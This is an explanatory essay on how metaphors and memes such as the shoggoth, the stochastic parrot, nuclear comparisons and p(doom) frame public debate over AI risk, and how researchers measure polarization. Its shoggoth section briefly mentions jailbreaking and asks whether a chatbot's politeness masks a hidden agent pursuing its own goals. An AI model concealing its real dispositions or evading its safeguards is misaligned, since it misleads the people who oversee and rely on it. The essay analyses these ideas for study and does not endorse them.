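# How provocative metaphors and memes affect public debate over AI risk

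## What framing and polarization mean, and how to tell whether a message divides people

Public debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies largely on imagery. Scientists, company heads and campaigners have compared AI to nuclear weapons, an alien species, a parrot and a monster in a mask. These comparisons are easy to repeat and make an abstract subject easy to picture. Critics object that they also split the public into camps and turn potential allies against each other. Testing this claim empirically requires some terms from communication research and political science, and a little arithmetic.

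### Frames, metaphors and memes

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some features and leaves others out. Scholars use the word in several competing senses, but most start from Robert Entman's definition. *Framing Theory*, a course text on journalism, quotes Entman as saying that a person who frames an issue "selects some aspects of a perceived reality and makes them more salient" to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy.

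An example is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023. Its signatories called for governments and others to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes a problem and a level of urgency but no cause or specific remedy, and it leaves out harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Journalists then reframed it. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how American media portray AI, notes that headlines implied extinction might be near, while some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period.

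A frame of this kind also carries information. A reader who didn't know that leading researchers worry about extinction learns this from the statement. If her opinion then changes, the new fact alone may have changed it, rather than the emphasis. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hold the facts constant and vary only the presentation.

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another and leads readers to carry over some of its properties. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticizes utopian and dystopian writers alike for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Species compete, spread and displace one another, so a reader who accepts the comparison may expect AI to have interests of its own before she has heard an argument for it. The essay instead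 compares AI to normal technologies such as electricity and the internet, which also creates expectations, in this case of slow adoption and human control. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), a podcast interview with Narayanan, opened by contrasting the view of AI as an "alien mind" or new species with the view that it is closer to past inventions.

A meme is a short phrase or image that people copy, alter and pass on, mostly online. One that spread widely in AI circles is "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability a person gives to AI causing a catastrophe. Morris puts the figure at nearly 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known predictor of human extinction, and at 10%, 20% or 50%, depending on the interview, for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The format is easy to copy because each new speaker only has to change the number. The term doesn't specify which catastrophe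 or by when, so two people with the same p(doom) may have quite different things in mind.

Metaphors, memes and frames overlap. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", a metaphor that became a meme. The shoggoth, a tentacled monster behind a smiling mask, is another metaphor that became a meme. Both also work as frames.

### Who is arguing

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the broadcaster NPR, warns against picturing "a clash between two opposing sides". Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared manifesto-like texts from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, stresses existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future. Its staff expect an AI more capable than humans to pursue goals of its own, and they want governments to halt or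 strictly control development. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) stresses harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, lost jobs or damage to users' mental health. Its researchers want technology that answers to marginalized communities, who should be free to refuse a system even when engineers can build it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants faster development, believes more technology can solve any material problem, and treats regulation as an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a fourth position, that AI is an ordinary technology, though not a minor one. They expect its effects to arrive as fast as people and organizations change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that this framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

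These camps overlap. Morris sorts American media narratives into Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, and cites essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as examples of Hype, but both men also signed the extinction statement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle.

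The labels are themselves frames. Morris puts the linguist Emily Bender and others under "Denial", a word few of them would choose. An earlier scheme by Gilardi and colleagues, which *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarizes, had categories for existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks and "balanced risks". Morris reasonably objects that the name "balanced risks" strongly implies that this view is the correct one.

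### Kinds of polarization

Issue polarization means that groups move further apart in their views on a question. Mehlhaff, in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, speaks of "tightly knit, highly differentiated groups", which adds agreement within each group to the distance between them. If the average Democrat and the average Republican stay where they are, but the members of each party move closer to their own party's average, the public has become more polarized in Mehlhaff's sense.

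Affective polarization means that groups come to dislike or distrust each other more, regardless of their views on the issue. The standard measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers then subtract each respondent's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, report that the American gap grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. The increase came from lower ratings of the other party rather than higher ratings of people's own.

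This dislike extends beyond politics. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two applicants for a college scholarship, and about 80% of partisans picked the one from their own party. Fewer than 30% chose the applicant from the other party even when that applicant had clearly better grades. Other measures overstate hostility between parties because they partly reflect a dislike of talking about politics. Many Americans object to a child marrying into the other party, but their objection falls sharply once an interviewer adds that the future spouse seldom talks about politics.

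Iyengar and colleagues point to settings in which affective polarization grew while differences over policy shrank. Researchers can also use the thermometer for groups other than political parties. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a survey of 1,800 Americans who rated people on their own side of a political issue and people on the opposing side. The average gap between the two ratings was about 47 points. In principle, a researcher could put the same questions to people who fear extinction from AI and people who think that fear is absurd.

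Elite polarization is division among politicians, experts, companies and commentators, which the wider public may not share. Members of Congress have moved apart on policy, but political scientists still dispute whether ordinary Americans have too. Such divisions can spread to the public through party cues, which are signals from a leader or party about which position its supporters should take.

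Much of the writing that calls the AI debate "polarized" concerns elites or the stories they tell. Morris applies the word to caricatures in the media, while Kapoor and colleagues apply it to communities of thinkers. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars, who saw the dominant stories as split between threat and miracle cure. None of these works measured whether the public's views had moved further apart, and people can read extreme stories without believing them.

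People can disagree without being polarized. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed what prominent optimists and pessimists about AI said on the Lex Fridman podcast about extinction, jobs and social relationships. The speakers differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over morals. A dispute like that can last for decades, and it becomes polarization only if the two sides move further apart or come to dislike each other more.

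Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. The communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw linked it to the volume of media coverage. As *Framing Theory* (2009), an entry in a SAGE reference work, explains, audiences tend to rate an issue as more important when the media report on it more. A vivid warning might therefore make AI seem more important to the public without changing anyone's view of it. But if two parties already disagree about AI and seldom think about it, a burst of attention can make that disagreement affect how people vote.

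### A test for a dividing message

Suppose researchers show a warning about AI to half of a sample, chosen at random, show the other half nothing, and ask everyone whether AI concerns them. A regression, an equation that splits an outcome into contributions from several sources, then gives the test:

Y = a + b1(message) + b2(party) + b3(message × party)

Y is the outcome, here the percentage of people who are concerned. "Message" equals 1 for people who saw the warning and 0 for the rest. "Party" equals 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. With that coding the terms have plain meanings:

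- a is concern among Republicans who saw no message.
- b1 is the change that the message produces among Republicans.
- b2 is the gap between Democrats and Republicans without the message.
- b3 is the interaction effect, the amount by which the message's effect on Democrats differs from its effect on Republicans. It is also the change in the gap.

To illustrate these terms, suppose concern starts at 60% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans, and the two parties are equally large. Message A raises concern by 8 points in both parties. Message B raises it by 10 points among Democrats and lowers it by 4 points among Republicans.

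| Invented figures | No message | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned Democrats | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concerned Republicans | 50% | 58% | 46% |
| Average | 55% | 63% | 58% |
| Gap between parties | 10 points | 10 points | 24 points |
| b1 | – | 8 | −4 |
| b3 | – | 0 | 14 |

Message B raised average concern by 3 points, but it also more than doubled the gap between the parties. A campaigner who looked only at the average would count both messages as successes. Evidence that a warning raises concern therefore does not show whether it polarizes people.

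Researchers need both b1 and the interaction, b3, to tell whether a message drove one group away. If a third message adds 12 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans, the gap grows to 18 and b3 is 8, even though the message persuaded both parties on average. If those two effects were swapped, b3 would be −8 and the gap would shrink to 2. Researchers also need far larger samples to detect b3 than to detect an average effect, so a study that finds no interaction may have been too small.

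The equation can also group people by something other than party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how politically biased a chatbot seemed and measured whether people still agreed with misconceptions afterwards. One of its regressions had the same form, but replaced party with a score for each person's affective polarization. The regression also included each person's agreement before the experiment, which removes much of the noise from existing differences.

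The choice of grouping matters for AI because the camps in the debate don't follow party lines. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* identifies three camps on the American right, including religious and populist "Skeptics" who worry about workers, families and the power of large technology companies. A message could push these Skeptics and pro-business Republicans apart without changing the Republican average, leaving b3 at zero. To detect that split, researchers would have to compare the spread of answers within each party with and without the message.

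The equation is simpler for affective polarization. If Y is each person's thermometer gap, Y already measures division, so the message's average effect on Y is its effect on polarization. We can't determine from the percentages in the table whether Message B widens that gap.

### Cause and timing

Survey experiments can show that a message changed people's answers because researchers randomly assign the text or image each person sees before answering. The groups therefore differ beforehand only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a chance difference is plausible. However, party is not randomly assigned, so if a message moves Democrats and Republicans differently, the reason may be age, religion or education rather than party loyalty. Survey experiments are also artificial, since participants typically see one message once and answer within minutes, without hearing an opponent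 mock it.

Outside a survey, people choose what they read and watch, which makes the effects of a message hard to isolate. Iyengar and colleagues note that the most polarized people are also the most eager to watch partisan television news, so watching could cause hostility or hostility could cause watching. Researchers sometimes address this problem with a natural experiment, in which something other than people's own choices varies their exposure. Lelkes and colleagues used differences in state laws that affect internet access, and found that access raised affective polarization slightly. Boxell and colleagues found that affective polarization had grown most among the people least likely to be online. A viral image of AI is even harder to study this way, because it reaches every state in the same week.

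Repeated polls and case histories mostly establish timing. If a warning spreads in May and the party gap is wider in July, the warning may have caused the change, but so may anything else that happened in those weeks. Even the timing can be uncertain. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) stresses that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and date, and found too few high-quality studies that track opinion over time. A single poll can show how divided people were when it was taken, but not a trend. Signature lists and records of public quarrels show who sided with whom, but not why. Interviews such as those by Chubb and colleagues are evidence of what experts believe about the effect of stories.

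Timing can still rule out a cause. If the gap between the parties had reached its full size before anyone saw the warning, the warning did not cause it.

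## Where the main images came from and what each one claims

Most of the images in this debate first appeared online or in a dated paper, so researchers can trace their origins closely. They can also see what the makers meant, which is often quite different from what the images came to mean.

### The shoggoth

The American horror writer H.P. Lovecraft described shoggoths in *At the Mountains of Madness*, a novella he wrote in 1931 and published in 1936. They are shapeless masses that an alien race bred as slaves. They grow eyes and limbs to suit each task and eventually rebel. *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, picked out passages that fit chatbots well. In one, the shoggoths seem to converse with their masters by mimicking their voices.

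In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci traced the shoggoth's link to AI through 1,271 posts on X (formerly Twitter), along with forums and press articles. They found a forerunner in 2015, when Google researchers were working on DeepDream, software that filled ordinary photographs with animal faces and eyes. Someone leaked one of its images to Reddit, and a commenter asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. For the next seven years, people who made the comparison were mostly referring to AI-generated pictures.

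The drawing that became famous shows the AI itself as the monster. On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user complained that people couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and so had modified it to make it understandable. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude black-and-white sketch of two matching tentacled creatures. One was labeled "GPT-3", and the other, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), wore a small smiley mask.

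The sketch got about 600 likes in two months, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. On 5 February 2023 @anthrupad posted a far more elaborate version, with labels for the stages of training. Elon Musk posted another version later that month, which got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. In March Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used @anthrupad's drawing to explain how companies train language models, in a thread with almost 700,000 views. The New York Times explained the meme on 30 May.

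Goujon and Ricci nevertheless compare the early versions to a shibboleth, a password that members of a group use to recognize each other. Enthusiasts put the monster on mugs, stickers and soft toys. We can't tell from likes and views how many people outside that group saw it or what they thought of it.

Comparing the parts of @anthrupad's drawing with what engineers do at each stage helps show how accurately it depicts the technology.

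| Part of the drawing | Training stage | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Tentacled body | Pretraining | They feed the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust it to predict which piece of text comes next. |
| Human face | Supervised fine-tuning | They train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. |
| Smiley | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and engineers adjust the model so that it gives highly rated kinds of answer more often. |

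The drawing's proportions were about right for its time. Pretraining used most of the data, and @anthrupad labelled the last stage the "cherry on top". The drawing also correctly shows that a pretrained model isn't yet an assistant. Such a model continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or a racist rant. In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture for a course on this kind of training, Lambert recounts the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation from January 2023. A pretrained model can simulate many characters. If trainers punish it for simulating bad ones, it starts simulating good ones and ends up playing a single character, the helpful assistant.

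The mask is the weak part of the picture. A mask leaves the face behind it unchanged, but fine-tuning and human feedback change the same numbers inside the model that pretraining set, so a finished chatbot contains no untouched monster. The changes may still be shallow, and users who get a chatbot to drop its polite manner ("jailbreaking") give some reason to think so. But it takes experiments to find out how deep the changes go, and the drawing assumes that they are shallow.

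The drawing also suggests that a single creature, with a nature of its own, is behind everything the model writes. In March 2023 a user of the forum LessWrong, Robert_AIZI, asked whether there was any evidence of such a "real identity", or whether a model might be just a pile of masks. The writer Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. Lambert separates three possibilities: training may conceal a stable agent, select one of many characters the model could already play, or construct a character where no single self existed. The difference matters for safety because a chatbot's polite behavior is poor evidence of what it would do in other circumstances if training conceals an agent, and better evidence, though not proof, if training constructs the character.

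People disagree about what the shoggoth means. Its creator told the New York Times that it stood for something that thinks in a way humans don't understand, and that the comparison didn't necessarily make the model evil or sentient. In *Meme in AI*, a message to a mailing list on American English, O'Toole (2024) quotes that account but reads the creatures as indifferent to what humanity wants. Know Your Meme instead defines the meme by the idea that companies mask the "true powers" of their chatbots to make them fit for sale. Someone who has seen the drawing may therefore think it means that people don't understand the models, that the models are dangerous, or that companies are hiding what the models can do.

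By December 2025, when shoggoth stickers turned up at a party during a large AI conference, Lambert thought the meme had become less about human feedback and more about how little anyone understands these models. He also says that reinforcement learning has grown recently, so the cherry no longer represents its size well.

Opponents soon borrowed the monster. In March 2023 "Beff Jezos", an account that campaigns for faster AI development, asked whether "the real shoggoth was the doomers we made along the way". The joke presents the people who fear AI, rather than the AI, as the monster. An earlier variation, from January, replaced the shoggoth with Leviathan, the giant that represents the state in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Five months later two academics developed a similar idea into an argument.

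### Markets and bureaucracies as older monsters

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepted the comparison but denied that it was anything new. Their *Economist* article, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), presented language models as younger cousins of markets and bureaucracies. Farrell's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) gives a longer version of the argument.

The argument starts from the problem of scale. No single mind can hold all the knowledge that a modern economy runs on, but prices summarize it. A maker of car batteries needs to know what lithium costs but doesn't need to know how it is mined. Bureaucracies sort millions of different lives into categories that officials can handle, and elections and polls reduce the views of millions of citizens to public opinion. These systems make large societies possible, but each can also ruin a person who comes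 into conflict with it, without malice and without anyone fully understanding how. Language models compress the written record into a usable form, as prices do with economic knowledge, and lose detail in the process.

Farrell concludes that people who fear a future takeover by inhuman intelligence are about two centuries late. He says machine learning systems will rise up against us no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies already have. He wants people to ask instead what happens when an official uses a language model to summarize someone's case. The reasons behind a model's output are much harder for a citizen to trace than the paper trail of an ordinary decision.

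This is a useful correction to the idea that anything vast and hard to understand must be alien. Its weakness, which a reader named Seth pointed out in the comments on the Language Log post, is that markets, bureaucracies and democracies would all vanish if humanity did, whereas people who fear extinction imagine an AI that would carry on without us. Shalizi's own summary, Three-Toed Sloth's *On Shoggothim* (2023), draws nearly the same distinction when it describes the older systems as ones that "actually run on human beings".

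Another commenter answered that Farrell and Shalizi understand this fear and think it is nonsense. That seems a fair reading, as Farrell states that none of these systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf. But the argument then depends on that premise, so someone who expects AI systems to make plans and act on them will find the comparison to markets interesting and remain just as worried.

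### The stochastic parrot

The parrot is two years older than the masked shoggoth and became known through a firing. On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote on Twitter that the company had fired her after a dispute over a research paper. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reported that searches for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the following week. Those figures appear to be on a relative scale, so they show a sudden spike but not how many people searched. Within two days of Gebru's post, MIT Technology Review had described the paper, which wasn't presented until March 2021. So from the start, journalists covered the parrot as a story about a company and its critics.

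*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about immediate harms. It criticizes the energy that training consumes, and datasets so large that nobody can document the racism and misogyny in them. The parrot appears in the sixth section, at the end of an argument about why readers trust text from a machine.

That argument begins with the linguists' view that a language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings. A language model's training data contains only forms, so Bender and colleagues infer that the model has no access to meaning, however fluent it becomes. Human readers can't help guessing at what a writer intended, even when there is no writer, so they supply part of the coherence they find. On this account, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using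 probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". The use of probabilities makes it "stochastic", which means random in a way that follows a probability distribution.

The authors also drew a practical warning from this, that fluent text can do damage when nobody is accountable for it. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls that this part of the paper had felt like "thin ice". In late 2020 engineers mainly used language models as components of other systems, such as transcription software, and few people read text that a model had composed. Two years later ChatGPT was producing such text for anyone who asked, so the warning became more relevant, whether or not the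 parrot metaphor is accurate.

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The joke applies the description to people as well as language models, which removes its force as a criticism. Alexander similarly wrote the next month that humans and language models are both prediction engines. Bender answers that people always experience form and meaning together, and that Altman was belittling human beings to make bigger claims for his product.

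After that, the phrase took on meanings beyond the paper's. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT". Bender dislikes some of what happened to it. She says people who identify with AI took it as an insult to the machines, then began using it to insult other people. Critics of AI also began using it as a quick way to dismiss the technology. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a later essay, says that language models "simply squawk". People now use the phrase for three different claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

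One concerns training. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes one of them explaining "parroting": the model follows a text piece by piece and gets a reward for predicting the next piece correctly. This accurately describes pretraining but leaves out the later stages of training, which mattered less in 2021 than they do now.

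Another claim concerns meaning, and philosophers and linguists still dispute it. Startwords' *Mapping latent spaces* objects that historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins that never had a single author with a clear purpose, so text without an intention behind it isn't worthless to them. This is a good reason to study what models write, but Bender and colleagues never denied that readers find meaning in it. The more direct challenge is that a model might need some internal representation of the world to predict text about it well. In an earlier paper, Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that no model trained purely on form could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", but language models now do far harder sums.

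"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) doesn't claim that models can only repeat what they have read, though that is the popular version. Bender says the paper used "stochastic" precisely because the output isn't verbatim, and she regrets that readers think of the bird rather than the verb "to parrot", which means to repeat without understanding. The popular version has some basis, because models do memorize parts of their training data. Bender and her colleagues warned that attackers could extract memorized private information.

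The mathematical results of 2026 refute the popular claim that models only copy, because nobody had written these proofs before. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published that proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

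These results don't contradict the claim about training, since a system that learned by predicting text may still produce new mathematics. What they show about meaning is less clear. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, no proof could show that a model has it. A defender of the parrot could add that mathematics is where a system can do the most with form alone, because a proof checker also works by formal rules, without any understanding of waves. But Bender and Koller had argued that a system trained only on form couldn't do a simple sum, so this defence conflicts with their argument. The defender's better reply is that today's models have had a great deal of training beyond text prediction, so they aren't the purely form-trained systems Bender and Koller wrote about.

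### Pandemics and nuclear war

People were comparing AI to nuclear weapons well before the extinction statement of 2023. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, from 2015, examines the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb.

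The statement is more cautious than its publicity. It puts extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without calling the dangers equally likely or equally well understood. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further and puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also adds a remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI would need the same level of effort. The release thus makes claims about the size of the danger and its priority, and suggests that governments should negotiate.

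The comparison between AI and nuclear technology has considerable merit. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) locates the similarity in "consequences rather than physics", since both technologies have civilian and military uses and some failures with either could be irreversible. Both also push rival states to race each other. Some proposals treat advanced computer chips like enriched uranium, as a scarce input that governments could track and withhold.

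AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that weaken the comparison. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has thousands, most of them harmless. States built the bomb, but private companies lead in AI. Uranium is scarce and nuclear plants are large enough to spot, whereas anyone can copy a trained model once its files are public. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and getting one changes a great deal at once, whereas the strategic value of AI comes in degrees.

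These differences weaken the case for copying nuclear treaties. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks identifies verification as the difficulty. A country may have to reveal strategically valuable information to reassure a rival that it is keeping an agreement, and better monitoring tools reveal more of that information. None of this shows that an agreement on AI is impossible.

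The two dangers also differ in how the harm would happen. Someone has to launch a warhead, but the AI that Yudkowsky and his colleagues fear would act on its own goals. Deterrence works by frightening the people in charge, so it wouldn't obviously work on such an AI. The evidence differs too, since nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945 and AI has never come close to causing an extinction. People who read about both dangers in one sentence may assume that AI shares some of the certainty of the nuclear threat as well as its scale.

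Hatz defends the analogy against this kind of criticism. Many of the works she reviewed don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. One lesson for AI is that rivals will resist a treaty that freezes the leader's advantage. Other authors use the same episode to show that radical proposals can be taken seriously for a few years after a technological shock. Hatz's defence is persuasive for researchers who compare the two histories, but weaker for slogans, which give readers the similarity without the differences.

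The pandemic comparison has had less scrutiny. Hendrycks used it to argue for preparing early, saying that the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The comparison holds there, because a country can't build an institution in the week it needs one. It also holds in that harm can cross borders whatever any one government does. But epidemiologists can make estimates from past outbreaks, and AI extinction has no such record. Companies also make money when their models spread, whereas few people want a dangerous virus to spread. In the United States, the comparison may also remind people of bitter partisan fights over masks and lockdowns, which the people who made it presumably didn't intend.

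### p(doom)

"p(doom)" borrows the notation of probability theory, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. The term reached the general press in 2023 from the same online circles as the shoggoth. Asking for a number is useful because when two people both say that AI "could" kill everyone, one may mean 1% and the other 90%.

Besides leaving the catastrophe and the date open, the number runs two judgments together. Leaving aside other routes to disaster:

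p(doom) = P(someone builds dangerously capable AI) × P(catastrophe if they do)

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will build such a system and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Ben is certain that someone will build it and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, but they may well disagree about whether to ban the system, because Ana thinks building it would be much more dangerous than Ben does.

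The number also depends on what a person expects governments to do. Someone who expects strict regulation will give a lower figure than someone who expects none, even if they agree completely about the technology. When critics hear a high p(doom) as fatalism and supporters hear it as a call to act, neither group can tell from the number alone which the speaker meant.

### The wider range of AI metaphors

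These are a small selection. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The list includes a brain, a slave, a mirror, electricity, a pollutant and a forklift for the intellect. Many are friendly. Making Science Public (2025), a blog on science and language, reports that most of the AI metaphors in a catalogue from August 2024 stressed wonder, usefulness or potential. "Assistant", the companies' word for a chatbot, is also a metaphor, though few people notice it.

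Maas also describes the problems each comparison brings to policymakers' attention. The shoggoth suggests that AI is inhuman, incomprehensible and deceptive. The parrot points to bias, mimicry and built-in limits. Nuclear weapons bring up races between states and the spread of dangerous technology. Farrell and Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies raise the question of whether a system serves the people it is meant to. These comparisons can lead to different policies. A government that thinks of AI as a parrot may order an audit for bias, while one that compares it to nuclear weapons may seek talks with China. So when two camps mock each other's images, they are often also disagreeing about whose problem should come first.

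In copyright lawsuits, the choice of comparison can decide whether AI companies owe artists money. Artists who sued the makers of image generators argued that the programs are "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work, which is close to the popular claim that AI models are parrots. Others have replied that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A judge who accepts the collage comparison may find that the companies infringed copyright, while one who accepts the inspector comparison may find that copyright law doesn't cover the training or that it permits the training as fair use.

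## What research outside AI shows about metaphor, fear and division

Most people meet a metaphor for AI in passing, in a headline or a post, and don't hear lawyers challenge it as a judge in a copyright case would. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how vivid language affects these readers, but mostly on other subjects, such as crime, climate change and American party politics. Predictions that AI rhetoric will persuade, frighten or divide the public rest largely on this research.

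### Metaphor and reasoning

The best-known experiments concern an invented city called Addison. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime there and asked what the city should do. Half of the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on Addison, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly wanted social reforms. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as what influenced them, while the vast majority named the crime figures.

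Four more experiments, with online participants, narrowed down the cause. When two reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", 71% of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement, against 54% of those who read "virus". The difference disappeared when participants instead thought of a synonym for one of those words and then read a report without the metaphor. In another experiment, participants chose which of four subjects to investigate before giving advice, and 40% in the beast group picked the police or prisons, against 22% in the virus group. Moving the metaphor from the first sentence to the last removed the effect, even though participants then saw it just before they answered. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next.

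They also compared the effect of metaphor with that of party. In the two experiments where a one-word metaphor had an effect, it shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8. Republicans also seemed to respond less to the metaphor. Their answers matched it 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 63% for Democrats and independents. If that difference is real, the beast metaphor would have narrowed the gap between the parties by moving Democrats toward the enforcement that Republicans already favored, and the virus metaphor would have widened it. However, those two experiments included only 85 Republicans.

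The experiments had no neutral version of the report, so they couldn't show whether the beast, the virus or both had influenced people. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that called crime simply "a problem". Participants ranked five policies taken from *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up by the original researchers. Across four experiments, one of them in Dutch, Steen and his colleagues found no effect of the metaphor. The first three had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. On a scale from 0 (both top choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement), the averages in the fourth experiment were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

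Reading about crime at all seemed to matter more. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version people read. Some of that rise may have come from a change in the question, which first asked about crime in America's top ten cities and then about Addison, where crime was surging.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one of the five policies had changed. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated neighborhood watch programs at 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated them at 37 in 2014. The researchers therefore counted these programs as reform and combined the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6% of the virus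 group. Under the old coding, the effect had gone in the opposite direction, so the result is fragile even if there is a good reason for the new coding.

Their second new experiment is better evidence because it left out the disputed policy and offered only police patrols or better education. It had 521 participants. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. A difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the metaphor had no effect. Patrols were also chosen by 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats, so the party gap was nearly three times as large as the effect of the metaphor, contrary to the original claim that the metaphor matters more than party.

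*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. It includes the four experiments by Steen and colleagues but not the first Addison experiments, which had no neutral version. On average, metaphors moved people in the intended direction by d = 0.11. The d value is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. An effect of this size means that a random person who saw the metaphor has about a 53% chance of scoring higher than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

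Metaphorical words alone had almost no effect (d = 0.04), while metaphorical concepts had a larger one (0.22). For example, election coverage that dwells on who is ahead treats politics as a game, whether or not it uses sporting words. But such coverage also gives readers different facts, so the metaphor may not account for the whole effect. The effect was larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and there was no clear effect on intentions. Effects were also larger in journal studies (0.13) than in dissertations and conference papers (0.05), which suggests that journals may have favored positive results.

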